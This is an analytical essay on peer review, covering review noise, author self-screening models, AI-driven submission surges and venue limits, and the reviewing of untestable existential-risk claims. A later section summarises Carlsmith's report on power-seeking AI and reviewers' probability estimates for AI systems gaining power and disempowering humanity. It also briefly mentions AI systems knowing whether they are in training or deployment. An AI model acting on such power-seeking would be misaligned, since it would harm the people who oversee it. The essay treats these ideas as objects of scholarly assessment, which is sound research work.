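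Whether a middling paper is accepted depends largely on which reviewers read it. A paper ranked between the top 10 and 25 percent deserves a place at the conference but has about a 50 percent chance of getting one. Using eight reviews instead of three would raise the chance of acceptance for a paper in the top 3 to 10 percent from 74 to 90 percent, but reviewing would take nearly three times as long. Bast suggests accepting more middling papers, or choosing among them by a lottery weighted by their scores, which would save the time that committees now spend debating them.

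Papers that reviewers can recognise as outstanding nearly always get accepted, but whether they also get a spotlight or an oral is largely luck. A paper in the top 0.5 percent has only a 37 percent chance of getting either. Reviewers do worse with papers whose importance becomes clear only later. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 now has more citations than all but two of those it accepted.

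An author whose paper is rejected after one enthusiastic review and two lukewarm ones learns little from the rejection, and another committee might well accept the paper. If all three reviewers find a paper clearly weak, the next committee will probably agree.

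## What acceptance tells a reader, and what weakens the signal

Readers can learn something from a paper's acceptance even when reviewers disagree as often as the NeurIPS committees did, because the author judged the paper before any reviewer saw it. If authors have some idea of how good their own work is and reviewers do better than chance, this screening makes the papers submitted to a demanding journal better than average.

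### A model of who submits

*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) describes this process with a mathematical model that Adda and Ottaviani built for grant competitions. Applied to publishing, the model has one elite journal with limited space and a mega-journal that publishes everything else.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | A paper's true quality, which varies between papers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 |
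| X | The author's private sense of that quality: θ plus a random error of typical size σX |
| Y | The reviewers' score: θ plus a random error of typical size σY |
| c | The cost of submitting to the elite journal, including the delay |
| v | The extra reward for publishing there instead of in the mega-journal |
| k | The share of all papers that the elite journal has room for |

Nobody sees θ. Authors decide whether to submit based on X, and the journal accepts every paper whose score Y reaches a threshold.

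Imagine the authors in a line from least to most confident, each with a position q between 0 and 1. Let a(q) be the probability that the journal accepts the paper of the author at position q. This probability rises along the line, because confident authors have better papers on average. Submitting is worthwhile when the expected reward, v × a(q), is at least c, so everyone above some cutoff q* submits. The author exactly at the cutoff breaks even:

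v × a(q*) = c

The journal also has to fill its space. The acceptance probabilities of all the authors who submit must add up to the share of papers it can publish:

∫ a(q) dq = k, for q from q* to 1

The journal adjusts its threshold until both conditions hold.

The first condition implies that the least confident author who submits has a c/v chance of success. If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, that chance is 0.2. If hiring committees start to value the journal more, so that publication is worth ten times the cost, authors with a chance as low as 0.1 will submit too. If the journal has room for a fifth of all papers and authors have σX = 1, solving both conditions gives the share of authors who submit.

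| Typical error in reviewers' scores | Reward is 5 times the cost | Reward is 10 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| σY = 1 | 55% | 74% |
| σY = 2 | 65% | 90% |

Authors' choices about whether to submit matter most to readers when reviews are poor. Suppose the noise in review scores has a standard deviation twice that of paper quality (σY = 2), and the reward for acceptance is five times the cost of submitting. If every author submitted and the journal accepted the top-scoring fifth of papers, the accepted papers would average 0.63 standard deviations above the mean quality of all papers. Because less confident authors don't submit, the accepted papers average 0.79 instead. If the journal could see true quality and accepted the best fifth of all papers, the average would be 1.40.

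### The loop between submissions and noise

Noisy review attracts submissions because it makes acceptance depend less on quality. Strong papers fail more often and weak ones succeed more often, so authors who would otherwise have stayed away submit. To review the extra papers, editors can ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less expert ones. Bergstrom and Gross expect either choice to make reviews less accurate, which would attract still more papers.

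Bergstrom and Gross think the loop normally stabilises, with more submissions and worse reviews than before, and that a collapse in which every author submits everything is unlikely. But the loop amplifies other changes, such as a rise in the career value of a famous journal, and prolongs temporary ones. After a single surge of papers, reviews stay less accurate for a while, which keeps submissions high after the original cause has gone. They suggest that this may be why changes in reviewers' behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic have lasted.

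Reviewers do more work when there are several elite journals, since a rejected author can try the next one. In Bergstrom and Gross's example, the journals also publish better papers as a result. When reviews are noisy, authors learn less from a rejection, so more of them reasonably try again.

In the extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many journals as they like. They then submit only the best fifth of papers, and keep submitting each one until a journal accepts it. Since every submitted paper is eventually published, reviewers' rejections improve the published list only by discouraging authors from submitting weaker papers.

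The least certain step in the loop is Bergstrom and Gross's assumption that more submissions make reviews less accurate. The NeurIPS experiments give some evidence against it, because the committees' agreement barely changed as submissions grew. A conference can recruit reviewers from its authors, so its supply of reviewers can grow with its submissions, but this protects the accuracy of reviews only if the new authors are able to review.

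### What a stamp is worth

Bergstrom and Gross take the reward v as given. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, asks how much of a reward readers have reason to give. If readers think better of papers with a journal's stamp of approval than of papers without it, an author gains from having the stamp. Fourie calls the difference the premium:

premium = share of stamped papers that are good − share of unstamped papers that are good

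A good paper here is one that careful expert review would pass, and Fourie assumes that experts always judge correctly the papers they read. But they have time to read only a quarter of the submissions, picked at random. The journal can either reject the rest unread or run them through a fast automatic check that passes 75 percent of good papers and 20 percent of bad ones. Papers that pass the check get the same stamp as those the experts accept, so readers can't tell which ones an expert has read.

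Suppose 400 of 2,000 papers are good. The experts read 500 and approve the 100 good ones among them. If the journal rejects the other 1,500, every stamped paper is good, but so are 300 of the 1,900 unstamped papers, or 16 percent. The premium is 1 − 0.16, or 0.84. If the journal instead uses the automatic check on those 1,500, another 225 good papers and 240 bad ones get the stamp. Then 325 of the 565 stamped papers are good (58 percent), compared with 75 of the 1,435 unstamped ones (5 percent). The premium falls to 0.52.

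| Share of all papers that are good | What happens to unread papers | Good among stamped | Good among unstamped | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Rejection | 100% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 20% | Automatic check | 58% | 5% | 0.52 |
| 60% | Rejection | 100% | 53% | 0.47 |
| 60% | Automatic check | 89% | 25% | 0.64 |

When 60 percent of papers are good, the order reverses. A journal that rejects papers unread then turns away so many good ones that readers have little reason to think badly of a paper without a stamp. The switch comes when 41 percent of papers are good. In general, if π is the share of good papers, h and l are the chances that a good and a bad paper get the stamp, and m is the share of all papers that get it,

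premium = π(1 − π)(h − l) / (m(1 − m))

The switching point depends on how good the check is. A check that never passes a bad paper always gives a higher premium than rejection does, while a poor enough check never gives a higher one.

A high premium benefits an author who has the stamp, but readers may care more about other things. An official who reads only accepted papers, for example, wants as few bad ones among them as possible, and rejecting every paper that no expert has read always serves that aim better. Fourie's result also depends on readers not knowing which accepted papers an expert has read. If the journal told them, they could value the two kinds of approval separately. The result also requires that a rejected paper never earn a stamp elsewhere, which is unrealistic wherever authors can try another journal.

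The treatment of unread papers also affects how much an author's reputation matters. Suppose 30 percent of papers from famous institutions are good, compared with 20 percent of papers from elsewhere. Among papers without a stamp, the gap between the two groups' shares of good papers is 8.5 percentage points if the journal rejects unread papers and 3.4 points if it checks them. Hiding authors' names from reviewers can't prevent reputation from mattering in this way, because readers see the names later.

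### When authors can run the check themselves

Authors can increasingly use the same automated review tools as editors. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an automated review before they submitted to its 2026 meeting. In August 2026 the makers of Refine, an AI referee for economics, announced partnerships with two leading publishers. Fourie cites a prediction that authors will run such a tool before submitting, so editors who run it again will find nothing new.

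In Fourie's model, authors can pay to fix whatever the check would flag without improving what the paper contributes. This doesn't help them with experts, who judge the contribution. It does help with the check, so authors fix their papers for as long as the stamp is worth the expense. When some authors with flagged papers pay and others don't, both choices must be equally attractive, which means that

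premium = f + κ/(1 − p)

where f is the fee for displaying the stamp, κ is the cost of fixing a paper and p is the share of papers that experts read. The cost is divided by 1 − p because fixing pays off only for papers that go to the check. Suppose there is no fee, experts read a quarter of the papers, and fixing costs 0.3 on a scale where a paper known to be good is worth 1. The premium is then 0.4. It depends on what it costs to get past the check, however accurate the check was in trials.

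If fixing a paper takes little enough effort, everyone does it and the check passes every paper. When 20 percent of papers are good, the premium then falls from 0.52 to 0.25. When 60 percent are good, it rises slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, because the check no longer rejects good papers by mistake. The premium is a poor goal for an editor, because an editor who cared only about it would be content to accept papers that nobody had examined.

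Fourie's formula holds only if good and bad papers take the same effort to fix. If bad papers are harder to fix, readers can still learn something from a pass. To keep a check informative despite AI, a conference therefore needs to make it easy for competent authors to pass and hard for everyone else.

### How AI has changed submissions

Jessica Hullman's *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) reports that by June 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) was receiving 500 submissions every 19 days, whereas the same number had previously taken about 60 days. Hullman calls the loop in which noise and submissions feed each other a "review death spiral". She also reports rapid growth at other venues, as do Arbuzov and colleagues and STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*.

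| Venue | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one review cycle | about 10,000 | more than 17,000 |
| NeurIPS | 21,575 in 2025 | 30,709 in 2026 |
| ICLR | 20,000 for 2026 | 60,000 for 2027 |
| STOC | about 800 for 2026 | 1,665 for 2027 |

AI is only one cause. ICLR's programme chairs point out that much of the growth in machine learning came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research. The field has more researchers, and many need publications to get jobs.

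AI probably weakens author screening in two ways. It makes papers less work to prepare, which lowers c. It also lets people write papers they can't judge, so X becomes a worse guide to θ. If authors had no idea how good their papers were, readers could infer nothing from the decision to submit, and acceptance would be only as informative as the reviews. STOC's organisers fear something like this. They say theorists have usually held back papers that fall short of the conference's high standard, but authors who don't know the standard can't be expected to do the same.

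Data from ICLR suggest that many newcomers are poor judges. About 20 percent of submissions to the 2026 conference had no author serving as a reviewer. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these papers and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. But the chairs also describe many papers from this group as excellent, so excluding them all would have lost good work.

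At *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL), editors desk-reject two thirds of submissions in some months, most often for breaking the format rules. Reiter (2026), who edits the journal, describes in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* receiving 40-page documents that had nothing to do with language processing, perhaps because an AI agent had sent them to many journals at once. Before rejecting a paper for weak content, editors typically look at it for 10 to 15 minutes. Reiter was at first dubious about desk rejection and now thinks it has become necessary, but warns that it harms unusual papers most.

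In Bergstrom and Gross's model, desk rejection by a single journal benefits authors, readers and reviewers, as long as the editor's first impression is reasonably accurate. But journals that share reviewers will desk-reject too few papers, because each gets the full benefit of another report while the reviewer's fatigue affects them all.

STOC's organisers worry about authors who use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem or the solution. If the proof is correct, acceptance is still a sign that the theorem is worth knowing, but a hiring committee can no longer take it as evidence that the author is a capable theorist.

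### STOC asks authors to explain their papers

STOC's 2027 rules are meant to restore that link. Every submission needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work, its context and what is new about it. Only the programme committee and the paper's reviewers can watch it, and they still judge the paper itself. According to STOC's call for papers, authors must also put their names on the paper, post an identical version on arXiv before the deadline, and disclose any substantial use of AI. No one may be an author on more than five submissions. The committee may desk-reject a paper whose main ideas are hard to find in its first twelve pages.

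The video could remain a useful check despite AI. A theorist who understands a proof can talk about it for half an hour without much preparation, while someone who doesn't would have to learn the subject or read from a script. But an AI system can write that script, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. Live interviews would be harder to fake, but the committee would have to hold 1,665 of them.

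Making submissions public can also discourage weak papers. Suppose a rejection that others can see costs the author r in reputation. An author with acceptance probability a then submits only if v × a is at least c + r(1 − a), which means that

a ≥ (c + r) / (v + r)

If v is 5 and c and r are both 1, the lowest chance of acceptance at which an author will submit rises from 0.2 to 0.33. An author who is certain of acceptance loses nothing extra, so this mainly deters weak submissions. It doesn't deter people who have no reputation in the field and don't want one. Naming authors also lets reviewers favour famous ones, as they did in the experiments that compared named and anonymous review.

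STOC's organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list has 1,665. It is too early to say whether the rules work, because nobody knows how many submissions there would have been without them, and the committee won't announce its decisions until February 2027.

### Limits on submissions

The most common response now is to limit how many papers each author may submit. Someone with four papers and room for two will usually drop the two that seem weakest, so a limit also leads authors to screen their own work, and it does so without depending on money. But it doesn't screen an author who has only one paper.

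| Venue | Limit |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers per author; one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors |
| STOC 2027 | Five papers per author |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | Three papers a year, of which at most two may be desk rejections |
| *Mind*, a philosophy journal | One article per corresponding author in twelve months |

The last two limits come from JPART, a public administration journal, and from Leiter Reports' *Limits on article submissions during a specified time period* (2026). ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* says that ACL is considering limits for the first time. ICML has instead tried to stop authors from splitting one result into many papers by telling reviewers to treat an author's other submissions as earlier work.

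A loose limit on submissions per author has little effect, since fewer than 0.2 percent of ICLR authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before. ICLR's separate limit for new authors has a larger effect, but in Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation it blocks only 3.6 percent of papers. Newcomers to the field lead 76 percent of the blocked papers, although the simulation gives them the same range of ability as everyone else.

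Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated a limit of two papers per lead author, which saved 24 percent of reviewing time. The papers that authors dropped were 0.34 standard deviations below average, and the ones they kept were 0.11 above it, so authors' own judgement helps select better papers. But about 6 percent of the papers in the top 3 percent never reached a reviewer.

Submission limits also affect people who have not exceeded them. If a professor reaches the limit, a student who wrote one paper with that professor may be unable to submit it. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* proves that when more than three authors are involved, a conference can't always enforce a limit without rejecting papers by authors who kept to it. Several conferences have rejected the excess papers in order of ID number. Li, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Accept More, Reject Less*, found that a better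 way of choosing which papers to reject could have avoided up to 19 percent of the unnecessary rejections in eleven years of ICLR data.

Counting a paper with n authors as 1/n of a paper toward each author's quota would treat collaborators more fairly, but authors could then add names to submit more papers. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make* (Shah, 2026) suggests a compromise based on how people divide credit. Surveys suggest that the lead author of a paper gets about 1/H of the credit, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. If each paper counts as at least 1/H of a paper toward the quota, a lead author who pads the author list can submit more papers but gains no credit overall.

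TMLR uses a more generous version of Shah's rule. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow two papers a year to someone who writes alone and nine to someone whose papers all have nine authors. Reviewers and action editors may submit twice as many, and desk-rejected papers count toward the limit. Under these limits, an author can gain credit by adding nominal co-authors, a risk Shah acknowledges for the general rule. Two solo papers give their author two units of credit, while nine papers with eight nominal co-authors give the lead author 9/2.83, or about 3.2. But the co-authors have to use up their own quotas, and they won't all want to do that for a paper they didn't write.

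### Fees, challenges and short summaries

Journals could raise c directly by charging for submission. Fourie reports that 118 of the 600 highest-ranked economics journals charge a fee, with a median of $125. A fee of that size is about 1 percent of what acceptance is worth to an author, so by Bergstrom and Gross's first condition, it would on its own deter only authors who think their chance of acceptance is below 1 percent.

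A much higher fee would deter more people, but many of them would be authors with no rich institution to pay it, whatever the quality of their papers. Bergstrom and Gross also expect a journal that raises its fee alone to lose its best authors, who can get into a cheaper journal, and to attract weaker ones hoping for less competition. They note that journals could pay reviewers instead, which would let editors find more good reviewers as submissions grew and so break the loop. If a journal refunded the fee on acceptance, only rejected authors would pay it, much as only they are hurt by a public rejection.

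Mu (2024), in *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review*, proposes charging for a second opinion instead of the first. A rejected author can pay to challenge the decision, which sends the paper to new reviewers. Suppose reviewers accept a good paper with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and a challenge costs 0.4 of what publication is worth. A rejected author will then challenge only if the paper is good, since 0.6 is more than 0.4 and 0.2 is less. Reviewers end up accepting 84 percent of good papers (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) and still only 20 percent of bad ones. If this leaves the journal with too many papers, it can raise its standard.

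Authors who challenge a decision could face a delay or have to write a statement instead of paying money, although AI has made statements easy to write. A more serious problem is that Mu assumes authors know how good their papers are. Overconfident authors would challenge too often, and people who can't judge what an AI system wrote for them would be guessing. Challenges also add to reviewers' work, so they suit a journal that wants fewer mistakes better than one with too many submissions.

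Arbuzov and colleagues would rather change how reviewers spend their time than limit who may submit. In their design, an AI system first screens out papers that are unclear or contain basic errors. It then drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, which the authors correct. For every submission, one author must serve as a reader. Each reader ranks summaries in sets of ten, and twenty different readers rank each paper. Only the highest-ranked papers get three full reviews.

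| Stage | Papers entering | Papers leaving |
|---|---|---|
| AI check | 1,000 | 800 |
| Ranking of summaries | 800 | 300 |
| Full reviews | 300 | 245 |

In the simulation, this takes 3.4 hours of expert time per submission instead of 6, and the conference accepts 95.5 percent of papers in the top 3 to 10 percent, up from 74 percent. Because each submission adds a reader, the number of readers grows with the number of submissions. Astronomers already do something similar at the ALMA observatory, where applicants for telescope time rank one another's proposals in sets of ten.

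The simulation assumes that a reader judges a paper from its summary about as accurately as a reviewer now judges it from the full text. That is plausible for an astronomy proposal, which is short, but less so for a proof or a long argument about AI risk, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. Authors could also learn to write summaries that rank well. The full reviews would catch some of the weak papers that advanced this way, but a careful paper with a dull summary would already have been rejected. Papers cut before the last stage also get no written review, so the design improves filtering but corrects fewer errors.

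The AI check in this design can't weaken the signal of acceptance at the conference in the way Fourie describes, because it is only used to reject papers, and every accepted paper still gets full reviews. Authors will still run similar tools before submitting. If that makes their papers clearer and removes basic errors, the check will have been of some use even if it leads to almost no rejections.

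### The stamp of a new journal

Unlike NeurIPS, a new journal in a small field receives few papers, because acceptance there is worth little to authors. If publication is worth only one and a half times the cost of submitting, then by the first condition only authors with at least a two in three chance of acceptance will submit. That would ensure good submissions if v and c were the same for every author, as the model assumes. But at a new journal they differ a great deal, and authors whose papers no conference would take give up the least by submitting, so the first submissions may include too many of those papers.

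Readers also don't know yet how strict a new journal is. Suppose a field produces 400 papers a year, 160 of them good, and a new journal publishes 20. If 18 of those 20 (90 percent) are good, compared with 37 percent of the field's other papers, Fourie's premium is 0.53. But a reader with no track record to judge by may think it equally likely that the journal is no better than the field as a whole, in which case only 8 of its 20 papers would be good and the premium would be zero. That uncertainty halves the premium for the reader, to about 0.26, even if the journal's reviewers do excellent work.

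The editors' reputations can make up for part of this at first. The Alignment Journal lists well-known people such as Vince Conitzer, who directs a cooperative AI lab at Carnegie Mellon University, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution. Reviewer abstracts can also show specialists how careful the journal is, though outsiders will learn little from them. ICLR's chairs say one purpose of review is to give non-experts a sign of credibility, but an official who has never heard of a journal may notice only that it is peer-reviewed and trust it as much as any other. A new journal would then benefit, deservedly or not, from a reputation that other journals had earned.

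Most of the remedies for overload would not help a new journal. With four papers under review, its experts can read everything, so it has no unread papers to reject or check automatically. A quota would exclude nobody, and a fee would drive away authors it needs. The journal announces new submissions, which makes public rejection possible, but this can discourage too many authors when the reward for acceptance is small. If v is 1.5 and c and r are both 1, an author needs an 80 percent chance of acceptance before submitting, compared with 67 percent without public rejection. Few authors can be that confident about a journal with no history, and some who stay away will have good papers.

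If the journal succeeds, it will have to decide what to do with papers its reviewers don't have time to review. It could keep acceptance meaningful by stating on each paper whether experts had reviewed it in full. A long queue would not prove that the journal was succeeding, however. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Manuscript submissions are up, that's good, right* (2025) argues that the number of submissions stopped being a useful measure of a journal's performance long ago, and that AI has made it even less useful. A better early sign would be submissions from authors who could have published the same paper at a leading conference.

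## Whether claims that cannot yet be tested can be reviewed

No outcome or proof can yet settle a claim that advanced AI has a one in twenty chance of ending human control over the future. An editor who receives a paper making such a claim must decide what reviewers can usefully say.

### What a reviewer can still check

Suppose a report estimates the chance that an engineered pandemic will kill most of humanity this century. The author multiplies four probabilities: that someone will try to make the pathogen (0.5), that they will succeed (0.4), that they will release it (0.2) and that it will overwhelm every defence (0.25). The result is 1 percent. No reviewer can tell whether that figure is right, but a careful one may find many other faults in the report.

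| What the reviewer checks | A fault the reviewer might find |
|---|---|
| Validity | The conclusion needs a fifth step, that the disease reaches isolated populations |
| Use of existing literature | The author overlooks published histories of failed weapons programmes |
| Clarity | "Most of humanity" means 51 percent in one chapter and 99 percent in another |
| Sensitivity to assumptions | A modest change in each number changes the answer many times over |
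| Stated confidence | The summary calls the estimate robust, although two of the numbers are guesses |

A reviewer can check how sensitive the estimate is to its inputs using only arithmetic. If each of the four probabilities could reasonably be 50 percent lower or higher, the answer could be anywhere from 0.06 to 5 percent. An author who reports 1 percent without that range claims to know more than the argument shows, and a reviewer can object to this without having a better estimate.

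Reviewers can also ask whether an author chose a suitable method. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) compares methods by their rigour, their handling of uncertainty, their demands on researchers with few resources and their usefulness for policy. It finds no single best method, but it also finds that researchers often repeat figures from poor versions of a method when better versions exist. An earlier working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), discusses ranking the methods, which would give reviewers a common standard.

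A reviewer can't tell from any of this whether anyone will try to make the pathogen, or whether the four steps cover every route to disaster. A report can be clear and valid but start from false premises, or be muddled and reach the right number by chance.

### Reviewers whom nobody can score

A medical journal can check its reviewers' verdicts by seeing which findings later hold up. Over 200 verdicts, a reviewer who is right 60 percent of the time will get about 120 right, and one who is right 40 percent of the time about 80, so the editor can easily tell them apart. Reviewers of extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because the forecasts cannot yet be tested.

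Agreement between reviewers is a poor substitute for a test. If two independent reviewers are each right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.52 whether p is 0.6 or 0.4. An editor who sees only how often reviewers agree therefore can't tell whether they are right slightly more or slightly less than half the time. If they are right less than half the time, the jury theorem implies that adding more such reviewers makes the majority verdict worse.

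Credentials have a similar weakness. A long list of publications on existential risk shows that earlier reviewers approved of someone's work, but nobody has measured how accurate those reviewers were either. A trial that planted faults in papers would measure only how well reviewers spot bad reasoning.

### Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a long report in April 2021 on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. In his announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he called the report's views rough and personal and invited comments from anyone.

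Carlsmith's report starts from the idea that money, computing power and freedom from human control are useful for almost any goal. A capable AI system with the wrong goals might therefore try to gain these things at people's expense. Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The systems he has in mind make plans, understand what gaining power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy.

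*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the outside reviews that Open Philanthropy asked for, along with some of Carlsmith's replies. By 2023 there were twelve public reviews. The table shows the range among ten of them and the medians of a later group of forecasters.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten reviewers | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems, at an affordable cost | 65% | 10–90% | 80% |
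| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| Systems with safe goals will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems will seek power and do great damage | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
| This will grow until humanity has lost all power | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |
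| **All six** | **5%** | **0.00002–65%** | **1%** |

The other two reviewers' estimates don't fit the table. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute divided the argument differently and put the total above 77 percent. An anonymous computer scientist skipped one premise, may have misread another, and put the total below 0.001 percent. The median of all twelve estimates was about 3 percent, but the highest was nearly four million times the lowest.

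The breakdown shows where reviewers with the same total disagree. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2 percent. Wallace thought people would probably not be able to build such systems by 2070 (10 percent), but that unsafe ones would almost certainly do great damage (95 percent). The engineer put these probabilities at 90 percent and 10 percent. If people built such systems tomorrow, Wallace's remaining numbers would imply a risk of about 17 percent and the engineer's about 2.5 percent. AI has improved so quickly since 2021 that the first premise may be settled decades before 2070, which would leave the two reviewers with very different estimates of the risk.

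### Objections to the structure of the argument

Several reviewers objected to multiplying six probabilities at all. People are often reluctant to call anything more than 90 percent likely, and six premises at 90 percent each multiply to only 53 percent, so a cautious person who uses this structure can hardly reach a high estimate of the risk. Soares would rather ask what has to go right for humanity to survive, which makes the same caution raise the estimate. If survival depends on three things and a cautious person gives each 80 percent, the chance of survival is 51 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent.

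In his review, Daniel Kokotajlo gave six probabilities that multiply to about 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. Eli Lifland added that the premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, such as people using a dangerous system that doesn't look attractive. A reader commented on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that defining the danger narrowly lowers the estimate by moving some disasters into another category, which may give readers a false sense of security.

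Other reviewers questioned particular premises. Thorstad and Ben Garfinkel thought the report needed a better argument that systems with many different goals would seek power. Ben Levinstein wanted more discussion of whether AI systems with safe goals would keep the others in check, and of people voluntarily handing over power. Wallace suspected that nobody could build such systems without learning a good deal about their goals.

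Editors hope for comments like these, which identify missing arguments, unclear terms and a structure that may bias the result. Readers can judge most of them without knowing what will happen by 2070. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called the report clear and well reasoned but its estimate much too low. A journal's single verdict would have hidden one of these views.

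A journal would also have asked fewer people. If an editor had picked three of these twelve reviewers at random, there would have been a 16 percent chance that all three thought the risk lower than Carlsmith's 5 percent, and a 5 percent chance that all three thought it higher. In either case, the editor's letter, whether enthusiastic or discouraging, would have reflected which reviewers happened to be picked.

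Carlsmith's employer commissioned the reviews, which Thorstad expected to make reviewers gentler. Thorstad still signed a review with an estimate 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. However, two reviewers stayed anonymous, and an academic economist declined to have a review published in this form, so some people were evidently uncomfortable with being named or having their reviews published.

Nobody certified the conclusion, and Carlsmith didn't have to accept any of the objections. In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent, higher than the overall estimates of eight of the twelve reviewers. An official deciding whether to believe the report would have found twelve incompatible answers, with the reasons for each.

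### What the forecasters added

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment recruited 21 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events, to review the report. They worked alone, then discussed their answers as a team. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the forecasters were more pessimistic than he was about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the rest.

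The forecasters' answers can be checked against each other without knowing the future, and they didn't fit together well. The medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2 percent, but the median direct estimate was 1 percent. This gap doesn't prove that any one forecaster was inconsistent, because medians don't have to multiply that way, but we would also expect it if breaking a forecast into steps lowers it. The forecasters also gave the AI systems in Carlsmith's first premise an 80 percent chance by 2070, but gave artificial general intelligence only 40 percent. The two definitions differ, but Carlsmith doubts that they differ enough to explain the gap.

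Carlsmith moved only a little toward the forecasters' view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how well a good record on short-range questions predicts accuracy on long-range ones. He also thought the last premise was largely a question of ethics, on which forecasters have no special skill. But he accepted that he should be slightly less confident, because their agreement would have made him more confident.

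Dividing Carlsmith's argument into premises also helped people who wanted evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his premises to narrower claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test this last claim on existing systems, whatever they think of his overall conclusion.

### Whether review would build methods or protect a school

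Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about probabilities but mostly accepted his question. Some critics of existential risk research think the field settled on its questions and definitions too early, and that the people who settled on them would also be the reviewers.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that one school, which they call the techno-utopian approach, dominates the field. They say it combines the hope that technology will let humanity's successors live far better lives with the views that total well-being is what counts and that the distant future matters most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that, under this definition, a world where people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years with little new technology would count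 as a catastrophe.

A reviewer trained in this school might apply the definition without noticing that it contains a moral view. Cremer and Kemp report that by May 2021 two of Bostrom's papers together had 1,046 citations, while one of the few papers with a different framework had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and the less-cited paper was many years newer.

They also object to ranking risks by whether someone can tell a complete story of how each would kill everyone. Data limit what researchers can say about climate change but hardly limit stories about AI systems that nobody has built, so the more speculative risk ranks higher. They argue that such rankings will partly reflect researchers' own preferences, biases and imagination.

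Cremer and Kemp want authors to define catastrophe precisely, state their assumptions, separate the likelihood of a disaster from its ethics, and use methods from climate science and disaster research. Reviewers could ask for all of these. If they asked every author how severe and how permanent a loss must be to count as a catastrophe, authors would begin to answer the question before submitting their papers, and readers could compare estimates. This is the best argument that review would build shared methods in a field that can't test its conclusions.

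So far, journals have not reliably reviewed claims that cannot yet be tested. The journal *Global Policy* published one of the works that Cremer and Kemp criticise most severely, Bostrom's essay on whether constant surveillance might be needed to protect civilisation from new technology. Their critique circulated as a preprint and became a book chapter in 2024.

The opposite argument is that review would entrench the dominant school. Suppose that 80 percent of a field's researchers belong to one school and 20 percent to another, that every paper goes to three randomly chosen reviewers, and that reviewers support only papers from their own school. A paper from the smaller school needs at least two reviewers from that school, which happens about 10 percent of the time. The smaller school therefore writes a fifth of the papers submitted but less than 3 percent of those published. If editors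 then choose reviewers from among published authors, the smaller school will soon have no papers published. Real reviewers are fairer than this, but where no experiment can show that a biased reviewer was wrong, editors have little to correct the bias with. The same arithmetic applies to votes on a forum.

### The exchange over expertise

In August 2023, eighteen researchers, including Thorstad, signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which grew out of a workshop that May. Gideon Futerman was the principal author. The signatories argue that the evidence is too sparse to make a decisive case for any single approach, so the field should pursue several. They also want the whole community, not just a few funders, to decide which approaches get support. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has published its own statement in favour of a pluralistic field.

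On peer review, the signatories ask only for more thought about what role peer-reviewed publications and other outlets should play. A critic on the EA Forum complained that the statement as a whole was too vague, since almost everyone welcomes some kinds of diversity and rejects others. Futerman replied that it had to be vague for people with such different views to sign it, and that it was meant to start a discussion.

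John Halstead, who has written on climate change as an existential risk, saw a tension in wanting both deference to experts and democratic control. He asked, in effect, which should prevail if most citizens rejected climate science. Futerman hadn't resolved this, and doubted that anyone in existential risk counts as an expert. The events the field studies have never happened, so it is unclear what experience would qualify a person to judge them. Futerman still thought review could help the field develop methods that people trust and could weaken the Matthew effect, but conceded that AI safety had developed shared methods without relying much on review.

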